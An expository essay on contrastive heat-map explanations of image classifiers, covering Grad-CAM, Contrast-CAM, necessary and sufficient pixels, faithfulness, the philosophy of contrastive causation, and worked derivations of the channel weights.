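# Contrastive causal explanations of image classifiers and the causal metrics that score them

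## Background on heat maps, gradients and interventions

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. A heat map is a common way to explain the label given to a single picture. It scores each pixel or region by how much it mattered to the label, and usually appears as a coloured layer over the picture, with red on the parts that mattered most.

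Different questions about the same picture call for different heat maps. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) uses a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird with a flat beak, which the network labels correctly. For the question "Why spoonbill?", the red region covers the bird's body, whose shape and colour are typical of the species. For "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", it moves to the neck, because flamingos have a long S-shaped neck and spoonbills do not. The body helps little with the second question because flamingos have the same body shape and colour, as AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) point out in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*. In their version of the example, the map highlights the whole bird when the question compares the spoonbill with a fox. P stands for the class the network predicts, here spoonbill,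 and Q for the contrast class, the one a questioner compares it with.

Anyone making or judging a heat map first settles the question it should answer, including which Q, if any, the question names. The next steps are to compute the map and score it, usually by altering pixels in order of their heat and recording how the network's output changes. The score also needs checking, because altering an image can change the output for reasons unrelated to the map. Only then can one decide which claims about the network the map supports.

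### Logits, softmax and gradients

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and P is the class with the highest. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

where $y_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Suppose a network knows only three classes and gives spoonbill a logit of 4, flamingo 3 and fox 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Adding ten to all three logits would change nothing, because only the differences between them count. The difference between the logits of P and Q is the margin. Here it is 1, which makes spoonbill $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as probable as flamingo. One consequence is easy to miss. If the flamingo logit fell from 3 to 1, the probability of spoonbill would climb to about 0.94 although its own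 logit had not moved. A change in the probability of P can therefore come from evidence about some other class.

A gradient gives, for each input, the rate at which an output would change if that input changed slightly and all the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation computes all these rates in one backward pass, from the last layer towards the first. Training uses this pass to adjust the network's weights. Explanation methods run the same pass on a trained network and can stop it at the pixels or at any layer in between.

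*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* is an early work that uses the slopes at the pixels as a heat map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) starts from a linear score, $w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a straight-line approximation holds:

$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + \nabla f(x_0) \cdot (x - x_0)$$

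and the gradient $\nabla f(x_0)$ takes the place of $w$. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, object that the reading breaks down in the very case that motivates it. The gradient of a linear classifier is $w$ for every image, so it cannot show which parts of *this* image mattered. In their view a non-linear network reduces the problem without removing it, which could explain why such maps are diffuse and respond strongly where there is nothing obvious to see. There is also the matter of size. A slope describes a small nudge, and painting out a beak is a large change.

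Most of what follows depends on Grad-CAM, which stops the backward sweep earlier, at the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a 5 by 5 pixel filter that slides over a 32 by 32 pixel image and computes one number at each position, producing a 28 by 28 grid. This grid is a channel (the slides call it an activation map), and its values are large wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Each filter produces one channel, so six filters produce six. Filters in the first layer often respond to edges and opposing colours, and those in deeper layers to larger structures such as eyes. According to the slides, transformers, a different design, have taken over vision tasks since 2021. Grad-CAM predates that change and is defined for convolutional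 channels.

### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Its channels respond to things like object parts but still have a spatial layout, which the later fully connected layers lose.

1. Feed the image through the network and store the channels $A^1, \dots, A^K$ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Pick a class $c$ and backpropagate its logit $y^c$, taken before softmax, to that layer. This gives a slope for every cell of every channel.
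3. Average the slopes over the $Z$ cells of each channel to get one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and set every negative total to zero (the function ReLU does this):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels smoothly between the old values.

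A layer might have just two channels, one that responds to pink plumage, with weight 0.5 for spoonbill, and one that responds to water, with weight −0.2. A cell over the body, where the plumage channel reads 4 and the water channel 1, gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell over the lake, with readings of 0 and 5, gets −1.0, which ReLU turns into 0. The gradient affects the map only through the two weights, which are the same for every cell, so some cells are hotter than others only because their channel readings differ.

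The accuracy of this approximation depends on the network. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weights as a "partial linearization" of the network after the chosen layer. If the network averages each channel over its cells and feeds the averages to a single linear layer, the logit equals the average over cells of the weighted sum in step 4 (before ReLU, and leaving aside constants), so the map is an exact breakdown of the logit by position. The breakdown is not exact if there are several fully connected layers between the chosen layer and the logit, as in the widely used VGG-16 network.

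The other losses occur in every network. VGG-16's last convolutional layer is 14 cells wide, so each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, and the finished map has a smooth outline only because it has been enlarged. Each cell also draws on a patch of the image much wider than its block. ReLU then removes whatever counted against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues want this because they think negative regions probably belong to other categories, and they found that maps made without ReLU were worse at locating objects. Someone asking about a second class may well want to see those regions. Contrast-CAM, which highlighted the neck in the spoonbill example, keeps most of the method but backpropagates a loss between P and Q instead of the logit of P.

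### Interventions, necessary pixels and sufficient pixels

An intervention is a deliberate change to one thing, made to see what else changes. Painting the spoonbill's beak grey and running the classifier again is an intervention, whereas none of the five steps changes the image. The idea has a philosophical background in manipulability theories, which treat causes as means of manipulating effects (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*). Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define interventions exactly for images. Every pixel gets a variable that is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if a fixed masking value covers it. An output variable is 1 if the classifier still returns its original class. Intervening means setting some of the pixel variables by hand and reading the output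 variable.

Two definitions follow, and both ask for a smallest set, one from which no pixel can be dropped.

- Pixels are *sufficient* if they produce the original class when everything else is masked. If the network still returns "spoonbill" for a beak on an otherwise grey image, the beak is sufficient.
- Pixels are *necessary* if masking them, with the rest of the image in place, changes the class. If greying out the beak alone turns "spoonbill" into something else, the beak is necessary.

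Neither property implies the other. In a photograph of two spoonbills each bird may be sufficient by itself, and then neither is necessary.

A sufficient set of pixels can also lose its label when more pixels are added, or keep it with very low confidence. Kelly and Chockler show a small set of pixels that is enough for a standard network, ResNet50, to return "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper says 10 in one place and 20 in another) changes the answer to "eft", a young newt, although the network classifies the complete photograph as a ladybug. In another of their examples, the sufficient pixels of a washbasin keep the label with a confidence of 0.04, against 0.6 for the whole image. Some researchers therefore include a threshold in the definition. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) counts a subset as sufficient only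 if the probability of the class stays above a level fixed in advance. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a tolerance ε and fills the masked pixels with draws from a reference distribution. Features are sufficient if keeping them holds the average prediction within ε of the original. They are necessary if replacing them brings the average prediction within ε of the average for an image with every feature replaced, which is a stricter requirement than a change of class.

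Fong and Vedaldi had earlier turned the same pair of ideas into optimisation problems. Their "deletion game" searches for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score drop sharply, and their "preservation game" searches for the smallest region that keeps the score high. They also saw that a region can be "removed" in different ways, and tried replacing it with an average colour, random noise or a blur. They argued that the meaning of an explanation depends on the meaning of the change made to the input. This applies to every definition above. For example, a beak may be necessary when it is replaced with grey but not when it is blurred.

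### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if it convinces people. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, describe a case where an explanation can have one property without the other. Suppose every training X-ray that shows a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, and the network learns to detect the cross. A heat map that highlights the cross is faithful, though a doctor would probably call it a bad map, while one that highlights the tumour is plausible but unfaithful.

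Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who could tell whether a heat map matched how the network works would already understand the network and would not need the map. They also reject testing faithfulness by measuring whether users perform better with explanations than without. As a counterexample, they imagine a text system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

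The Grad-CAM paper has evidence on both the readability and the faithfulness of heat maps, and the two should not be combined. Selvaraju and colleagues asked online workers which of two objects a map was meant to depict. The workers were correct in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant, and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method. This measures how readable the maps are. For faithfulness, the researchers covered patches of each image, ranked the patches by how much the class score changed, and compared that ranking with the heat map's. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. They infer that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the existing methods. The comparison favours Grad-CAM, but 0.254 is weak agreement, and covering patches is only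 one way of altering pixels.

### Why a heat map has no answer key

A classifier's labels are easy to check because somebody has recorded what each photograph shows, but no such record exists for heat maps. AlRegib and Prabhushankar note that the only ground truth available for recognition is the object label. A hand-drawn outline of a bird in a photograph cannot replace the missing record. Domeniconi and colleagues observe that some species appear in training photographs only against trees, so a network may base its answer partly on the trees, and a map that highlights the foliage could be correct. The correct map depends on what the network has learned, which nobody knows beforehand. Every weight and activation can be inspected, but using them to identify the pixels that mattered requires deciding what "mattered" means.

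Artificial images are a partial exception. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted six kinds of geometric shape onto busy picture-book scenes, using the same mix of scenes for every class so that the background could not indicate the class. Because their networks reached about 99% accuracy on new images, they treat the shape's pixels as the true map. This is reasonable, though a network might still use only the corners of a square. *Feature salience* (2026) also warns that if the added structure stands out to the eye, as an artificial lesion in a medical scan might, methods that merely respond to conspicuous things will look better than they are.

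For ordinary photographs, researchers need tests that don't require a true map, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe the reasoning behind the most common ones. A heat map implies that some parts of the input were more relevant than others, which researchers can test by erasing parts. Erasing the highest-ranked parts should change the decision, and erasing the lowest-ranked parts should not. Deletion and insertion, the two main causal metrics, apply this test pixel by pixel. Jacovi and Goldberg add that such tests assume the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption they report without necessarily endorsing. The photograph of two spoonbills shows how it can fail. If one bird is enough for the network, erasing either one barely changes the score but erasing both sharply lowers it, so no single number per bird can describe what each contributes.

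## What a contrastive question asks and in what sense its answer is causal

Philosophers debated "rather than" questions long before researchers applied them to image classifiers. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A farmer may blame the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may blame the government for not stocking enough food. Both causes are real, and Lipton suggests that the two people have different questions in mind. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why the famine happened in India rather than in some other country. Philosophers call the thing that did not happen the foil, and for a classifier the foil is the contrast class Q.

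Lipton argues that explaining P and noting that P rules out Q does not explain why P rather than Q, because it makes the foil irrelevant. A classifier returns a single label, so "spoonbill" excludes "fox" as well as "flamingo", and the same explanation would work equally well for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" and "spoonbill rather than fox".

### Lewis, Lipton and Miller

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A contrastive question asks only for the parts of that history that would not also have belonged to the history of the alternative. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also likes places with good friends and plenty of trains, but that would equally have been a cause of a visit to Oxford,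 so he leaves it out. Similarly, an answer to "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" mentions the flat beak but not the pink plumage, which both birds have.

Lipton objects that Oxford might have invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it caused the trip to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice. Lipton's difference condition, which Miller (2021) quotes in *Contrastive explanation*, therefore asks for two things: something that caused P, and the fact that nothing corresponding to it happened in the case where Q did not occur. Under this condition, the Monash invitation explains the choice only if Oxford did not invite Lewis.

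The two accounts differ when a photograph shows a spoonbill next to a flamingo and the network labels it "spoonbill". Lewis would accept the flat beak as a good answer, but Lipton would not, because the flamingo's neck is also in the picture and the real difference may be that the spoonbill is larger or closer to the centre. Anyone judging a contrastive heat map should therefore look at the evidence for Q as well as for P.

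Lipton admits that his condition works smoothly only when there are two actual instances to compare, such as one patient with a disease and one without it. A single photograph is only one instance. Miller deals with this by separating two kinds of question. "Why spoonbill for this photograph but flamingo for that one?" is bi-factual, because both outcomes happened and the two inputs can be compared. "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" is counterfactual, and someone has to supply a hypothetical case in which the network would have returned flamingo.

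Miller makes both kinds exact with a structural causal model, which is a set of variables together with functions that determine some of them from others. His example is a toy classifier that recognises small animals from five features. A bee has six legs, a stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes, no stinger and two wings. Any combination missing from the classifier's table gets the label "unknown". A contrastive cause of P rather than Q is a pair of settings of the same variables, $\langle X = x,\; X = y\rangle$, that meets five conditions:

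1. $X = x$ is part of a cause of P in the actual case.
2. Q is false in the actual case.
3. In some possible case, $X = y$ is part of a cause of Q.
4. The two settings have no value in common. This is the difference condition.
5. No larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

The answer to "Why bee, rather than fly?" is that the animal has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and only two wings. The animal's six legs also help to make it a bee, but condition 4 excludes them from the answer because a fly has six legs too.

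Miller also proves that changing all the cited features to the foil's values changes the output from P to Q. If the bee loses its stinger and two of its wings, the toy classifier returns "fly". If it loses only the two wings, the classifier returns "unknown", because no row of the table combines a stinger with two wings. It is therefore easier to stop the output being P than to make it Q. If covering the red region of a heat map makes "spoonbill" disappear, the region mattered to P, but by the theorem's standard a suitable change to the region should also make the network answer "flamingo".

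### From named features to pixels

Miller's variables are named, but an image classifier receives pixels. A photograph of a spoonbill differs from a photograph of a flamingo in almost every pixel, so condition 4 removes almost none of them. Someone has to choose larger variables, such as the shape of the neck, because a trained network doesn't come with a list of them.

A heat map also gives one number per region, while a contrastive cause is a pair of values. If the map colours a bird's neck red, that may mean that this neck counted in favour of "spoonbill" or that the missing S-curve counted against "flamingo", and the colour does not show what shape the neck would have needed. This leaves much of the interpretation to the reader. For example, AlRegib and Prabhushankar asked a network trained on 14 kinds of traffic sign why a no-turn sign was not a stop sign, and the map highlighted the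 bottom left corner. A person would probably have mentioned the missing letters. AlRegib and Prabhushankar argue that the network has learned to check for a straight edge in that corner because no other class has the stop sign's many-sided shape. This is plausible, but it rests on their knowledge of the dataset. Drawing such an edge into the picture and running the network again would test it.

### Three questions about one picture

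AlRegib and Prabhushankar sort explanations by the question they answer. Their main example is a photograph of a dog and a cat, which the network labels "bullmastiff". In their notation, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of features the network has learned and $Y$ is the class.

| Question | Name of the answer | Features sought | Answer for the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why P?" | Observed correlation | $\mathcal{T}_p$, chosen to maximise $\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}_p \mid Y = P)$ | The dog's face |
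| "What if not P?" | Observed counterfactual | $\mathcal{T}_{\hat{y}}$, the features in play after a change to those behind the label | The cat |
| "Why P, rather than Q?" (Q is boxer) | Observed contrastive | $\mathcal{T}_{p,q}$, built from $\mathcal{T}_p \cap \mathcal{T}_q$ | The heavy jowls and the presence of the cat |

"Observed" means that the network has already made its decision and the explanation looks back on it.

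The contrastive feature set is defined as an intersection, so it contains what two classes share. For spoonbills and flamingos, that is the pink body, which a contrastive answer should leave out. Read more charitably, a "feature" is a variable such as neck shape, on which both classes depend but with different values. The set then includes the neck, but it still includes body colour, since both classes depend on that too. To exclude it, the definition needs something like Miller's condition 4. The maps are computed from gradients and not from this formula, so the flaw in the definition does not by itself make the maps wrong.

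### Changing the label and changing the image

AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe a contrastive explanation as an intervention on the label, written $\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T} \mid do(Y))$. The *do* operator, which they take from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, marks a variable that someone has set rather than merely observed. Here, the photograph of the spoonbill stays the same, and we suppose that the network called it a flamingo. Prabhushankar and colleagues express the contrast as a gradient, the change in the network's parameters needed for it to return "flamingo" for the same picture.

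Taken literally, the notation does not express a contrast. In a classifier the features produce the label, and under the rules of the *do* operator, setting an effect to a value does not change its causes. Hence $\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T} \mid do(Y = Q)) = \mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T})$ for every Q, and "rather than flamingo" would get the same answer as "rather than fox". In practice, the researchers change the target class in a loss function before they compute the gradient, which changes the question but not the image or the network's output.

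Lipton and Lewis disagree about what would have been different earlier if a later outcome had been different. According to Lipton, Lewis thought that the past would have stayed the same and the laws of nature would have been broken. Lipton finds this incredible, and prefers to hold the laws constant and let the past vary. For a classifier, the trained weights correspond to the laws and the image to the past. By this analogy, the contrastive gradient follows Lewis because it pairs the same image with a different network, while editing the image until the unchanged network returns "flamingo" follows Lipton. A user who wants to know what in the image made the difference presumably wants the edited image. Prabhushankar and colleagues mention one method that edits images, by Yash Goyal and others, which uses a second image to alter the first until the prediction changes from P to Q. They present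 their own method as a way to get a contrast without changing the input.

The 2020 paper uses the phrase "visual causal explanations" for simplicity, but notes that such explanations do not allow causal inference in Pearl's sense. The 2022 paper describes its counterfactual and contrastive explanations as "not interventionist from a causal perspective" and does not treat the highlighted features as causal factors. It defends this on practical grounds, arguing that trying every possible intervention would be long and complex, and that it is hard to be sure an effect comes from the intervention rather than from an uncontrolled factor.

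AlRegib and Prabhushankar also say that active interventions are impossible on some data, such as seismic sections, which are images of underground rock. I think this confuses the causes of a thing with the causes of a classifier's output, which Miller distinguishes. Having eight legs causes the toy classifier to return "spider", but it doesn't cause an animal to be a spider; its genes do. Similarly, nobody can move a fault in the rock, but anyone with the network can alter the pixels that show the fault. Whether the network's output on the altered image is meaningful is a separate question.

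Still, a gradient carries some causal information about the network, which the word "correlation" leaves out. Each slope is the effect of a tiny intervention on one activation, calculated from the network's equations without carrying out the intervention. The slope does not give the effect of a change as large as bending a neck. Averaging the gradients and multiplying them by the channels moves the map even further from the effect of any single intervention. Supporting the claim that the neck made the difference between P and Q therefore requires changing the neck.

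### The completeness argument

AlRegib and Prabhushankar make a further claim, that answers to the three questions add up to a complete explanation, one that accounts for every class probability. They start from a network with two classes, where $\mathbb{P}(P) + \mathbb{P}(Q) = 1$. They split each term by the law of total probability, according to whether a feature set is present or not, and apply Bayes' theorem to get

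$$1 = \mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}_p \mid P)\,\mathbb{P}(P) + \mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}_q \mid Q)\,\mathbb{P}(Q) + \mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}_p^c \mid P)\,\mathbb{P}(P) + \mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}_q^c \mid Q)\,\mathbb{P}(Q)$$

where $\mathcal{T}_p^c$ is the complement of $\mathcal{T}_p$. They assign $\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}_p \mid P)$ to "Why P?", $\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}_q \mid Q)$ to the contrastive question, and the two terms with complements to "What if not P?". Each kind of map is supposed to maximise its own terms, so they conclude that adding the three maps together gives a complete explanation.

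The decomposition is correct for any feature set. The four terms would still add up to one if $\mathcal{T}_p$ were "the top left pixel is blue". The equation therefore cannot show that the network's features, or these three questions, are the right ones.

The maximising step fails because no explanation can maximise both terms for P. Given P, a feature set is either present or not, so $\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}_p \mid P) + \mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}_p^c \mid P) = 1$, and the two terms always sum to $\mathbb{P}(P)$. Suppose $\mathbb{P}(P)$ is 0.7. If $\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}_p \mid P)$ is 0.9, the terms are 0.63 and 0.07. With a much worse feature set, for which $\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}_p \mid P)$ is only 0.2, they are 0.14 and 0.56. Raising one term lowers the other by the same amount.

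The argument needs $\mathcal{T}_p^c$ to have two different meanings at once. AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe it as the features not used to decide on P, such as the cat's features when the decision rests on the dog. But the law of total probability requires it to be the event that $\mathcal{T}_p$ is absent, and a picture can contain both dog and cat features, as theirs does. A smaller problem is that $\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}_q \mid Q)$ involves only Q, so it belongs to the question "Why Q?" and leaves out the contrast with P.

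The paper also offers a visual check, in which the three maps together highlight all of a seismic section. Grad-CAM and the counterfactual map nearly guarantee this by themselves. The counterfactual map is Grad-CAM with the sign of the gradients reversed, so every cell whose weighted total is not zero is positive in one of the two maps, just as every nonzero cell would be positive in either a grid of random numbers or its negative.

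Sorting the questions this way is still useful because each calls for a different experiment. For "Why bullmastiff?", one can cover the dog's face and check whether the label changes. "What if the bullmastiff were not there?" requires covering the whole dog and recording the new label, which reversing the sign of a gradient does not do. For "Why bullmastiff, rather than boxer?", one can alter the snout and measure how the margin between the two classes changes.

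### Choosing Q

ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train many of these networks, has 1,000 classes, so every picture allows 999 contrasts. Prabhushankar and colleagues computed all 999 for the photograph of the dog and the cat, and report that most of them give the same map. The maps for "Why bullmastiff rather than golf ball?" and "Why bullmastiff rather than minibus?" both highlight the dog's face, as does the map for plain "Why bullmastiff?" Their evidence is a mean map and a variance map for this one picture, and they give no measure of how similar the 999 maps are.

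Lipton's account makes the result unsurprising. In his view, a foil narrows a question by holding fixed whatever the two cases have in common. A dog's whole face counts as a difference from a golf ball because the two share almost nothing. The map contrasting a boxer with a bullmastiff, which share nearly everything, highlights the snout. Prabhushankar and colleagues found similarly specific answers on datasets of closely related classes, such as the roof when they contrasted a convertible with a coupé. People also seem to prefer near foils. In *Contrastive Explanation*, an earlier version of his paper, Miller (2018) considers "Why crow rather than magpie?" a more likely question than "Why crow rather than emu?".

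A class that looks similar is therefore a sensible Q for checking whether a network has learned a fine distinction. A developer who wants to repair a network may do better to pick Q from the classes it often confuses, found by counting its errors on test images. If the network has misclassified a particular image, the obvious Q is the correct label. Lipton gives the parallel example of a car that belches black smoke. A full list of the smoke's causes would include many things the engine needs to run at all, so asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is far more likely to lead to the fault.

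Choosing the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit, requires no human judgement, so it suits a test over thousands of images. It works less well when the picture contains several objects. In the photograph of the dog and the cat, the runner-up might well be a kind of cat, and the map would then compare two animals without showing what distinguishes a bullmastiff from a boxer. The runner-up should at least differ from P. When Prabhushankar and colleagues set Q equal to P, the question became what was keeping the network from full confidence, and the map highlighted the cat.

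When a user asks the question, their choice of Q should normally take priority, even if it is a distant class and the resulting map is uninteresting. Miller points out that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and that Q is what they expected instead. Someone who asks why a bird is a crow rather than a magpie already knows that it is a bird, so they learn nothing from a map of its beak and feathers.

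In a published comparison, the researchers should fix the rule for choosing Q before they look at any maps, because with 999 choices for each picture, they could easily find one that gives a persuasive map.

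## Computing a contrastive heat map from gradients

Once P and Q are fixed, Contrast-CAM computes the map with one forward and one backward pass. Prabhushankar and colleagues replace Grad-CAM's logit with the training loss the image would have if it were labelled Q.

1. Run the network on the image and note the predicted class P.
2. Choose Q and compute the cross-entropy loss towards it, $J = -\log p_Q$. This is close to zero if the network already gives Q a high probability, and large if it does not.
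3. Backpropagate $J$ to the last convolutional layer, then weight the channels, combine them and enlarge the result as in Grad-CAM.

A channel gets a positive weight if strengthening it would raise the loss, that is, make Q less probable. Hot cells are therefore evidence against Q.

The 2020 description has no ReLU, but the 2022 formula from AlRegib and Prabhushankar includes one. ReLU removes the negative cells, which hold the evidence in favour of Q.

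### What the loss does to the channel weights

Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives

$$J = -y_Q + \log \sum_j e^{y_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial y_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = Q]$$

where the last term is 1 for class Q and 0 for every other class. A channel can affect the loss only through the logits, so the chain rule turns these slopes into a mixture of Grad-CAM weights. If $\alpha_k^i$ is the Grad-CAM weight of channel $k$ for class $i$, the Contrast-CAM weight is

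$$w_k = \sum_i p_i\,\alpha_k^i - \alpha_k^Q = \sum_{i \neq Q} p_i\,(\alpha_k^i - \alpha_k^Q)$$

The first form is the probability-weighted average of the Grad-CAM weights over all classes, minus the weight for Q. The second form is equal to it because the probabilities sum to one. Each bracket in the second form is the channel's weight in the gradient of the margin of class $i$ over Q. If the network gives P a probability near 1, the bracket for P dominates and $w_k$ is nearly $\alpha_k^P - \alpha_k^Q$, the channel's weight for the margin of P over Q. At lower confidence, comparisons between Q and other classes also affect the map.

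The formula does not single out P, which dominates the map only to the extent that its probability dominates. Suppose a network gives spoonbill a probability of 0.40 and egret 0.35. The maps for "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" and "Why egret, rather than flamingo?" are identical, because the computation does not depend on which class is chosen as P.

### A worked example

Take a network with three classes that gives spoonbill a probability of 0.7, flamingo 0.2 and fox 0.1. Its last convolutional layer has a body channel, with Grad-CAM weights of 1, 1 and −0.5 for the three classes, and a neck channel, with weights of 0.6, −0.4 and 0. The probability-weighted averages are

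- body: 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85
- neck: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.34

Subtracting the flamingo weights leaves −0.15 for the body and 0.74 for the neck, and subtracting the fox weights leaves 1.35 and 0.34. To calculate heat from the weights, suppose a cell over the bird's body has readings of 4 in the body channel and 0 in the neck channel, and a cell over its neck has readings of 1 and 3. The table gives the heat in each cell before any ReLU, for Contrast-CAM and some alternatives.

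| Quantity backpropagated | Body weight | Neck weight | Heat over body | Heat over neck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of spoonbill (Grad-CAM) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 4.00 | 2.80 |
| Loss towards flamingo | −0.15 | 0.74 | −0.60 | 2.07 |
| Loss towards fox | 1.35 | 0.34 | 5.40 | 2.37 |
| Margin over flamingo | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Margin over fox | 1.50 | 0.60 | 6.00 | 3.30 |
| Loss towards spoonbill (Q = P) | −0.15 | −0.26 | −0.60 | −0.93 |
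| Probability of spoonbill | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

Contrast-CAM correctly moves the peak to the neck for flamingo and to the body for fox. However, the small negative weight on the body in the flamingo row is misleading. Spoonbill and flamingo have the same body weight, so the body does not help separate them, and its weight in the margin is exactly zero. The −0.15 comes entirely from the fox class, as 0.1 × (−0.5 − 1). A user who saw the body coloured as evidence for flamingo would be seeing the effect of fox, which was not part of the question.

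Backpropagating the margin avoids this leak. *Finer-CAM* (2025) does this with a visually similar class as Q, because features that support the target class may also support classes that look like it. It can also combine the maps against several similar classes into one. The margin seems the better choice for someone with a particular Q in mind, since it involves only the two classes in the question. The two methods give almost the same map when the network is very confident.

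### Setting Q equal to P

The formula also explains why the map shows what holds confidence down when Q is the predicted class itself. Write $\beta_s = p_s/(1-p_P)$ for the share of the leftover probability that goes to class $s$. Then

$$w_k = (1 - p_P)\Big(\sum_{s \neq P} \beta_s\,\alpha_k^s - \alpha_k^P\Big)$$

A channel gets a positive weight if it supports P's rivals, taken together, more than it supports P. In the photograph of the dog and the cat, channels that respond to the cat get positive weights. In the spoonbill example both weights are negative, so neither channel supports the rivals more than P, and applying ReLU would leave the map blank.

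The counterfactual map of Selvaraju and colleagues has a similar purpose, but its weights are $-\alpha_k^P$, which leaves out the rivals. If $\alpha_k^P$ is zero for a channel that strongly supports a rival, the counterfactual map gives that channel no weight, but the contrastive map with Q equal to P does.

The Q = P map becomes unstable as the network's confidence approaches 1. All its weights shrink towards zero with the factor $1 - p_P$, which is 0.3 in the example and 0.0001 for a network that is 99.99% confident. The map's pattern depends on how the small remaining probability is divided among perhaps 999 other classes, and a slight change to the image can change that division. Viewers rarely notice that the weights have shrunk, because plotting software usually stretches each map to fill the colour scale.

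Rounding makes the problem worse. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. When the leftover probability is smaller than that, $p_P$ can round to exactly 1. The term with $\alpha_k^P$ then drops out while the rivals' tiny terms remain, and the map no longer compares P with anything. High confidence doesn't cause this problem when Q is a different class from P, because the margin between the two classes remains.

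### Backpropagating from the probability

Most software backpropagates from the logit because its classifiers end there. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, start from the softmax probability instead. They first define a weighted contrast, which subtracts from the map of a target class $t$ the maps of all the other classes:

$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \beta_s\,\phi^s$$

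Here $\phi^s$ is the ordinary map for class $s$, and $\beta_s$ is again that class's share of the probability not assigned to $t$. They prove that backpropagating from $p_t$ gives the same map up to a positive factor, so the method needs one backward pass instead of one per class. For Grad-CAM, they leave out the ReLU.

Their argument for subtracting begins with a linear classifier. If we add the same amount to one feature's weight in every class, all the logits shift equally, so no probability changes for any image, but the feature's score in a single-class explanation changes. An explanation of the classification should not depend on something that cannot affect it. Contrast-CAM and the margin also meet this requirement, because the coefficients they put on the logits add up to zero.

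The connection with Contrast-CAM is closer than the different descriptions suggest. The slope of a probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial y_i} = p_t\,(\mathbf{1}[i=t] - p_i) = -p_t\,\frac{\partial}{\partial y_i}(-\log p_t)$$

which is the slope of the cross-entropy loss towards $t$ multiplied by $-p_t$. Multiplying the Q = P weights in the table by −0.7 indeed gives the weights in its last row. Similarly, the Contrast-CAM map for "rather than flamingo" is Wang and Wang's map for flamingo with the sign reversed and the size changed. The two methods contain the same information if neither uses a ReLU. With one, they keep opposite halves of it.

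The two maps do answer different questions by default. The probability map for P compares spoonbill with a blend of its rivals, which in the example is two thirds flamingo and one third fox. Backpropagating the margin over fox compares spoonbill with fox alone.

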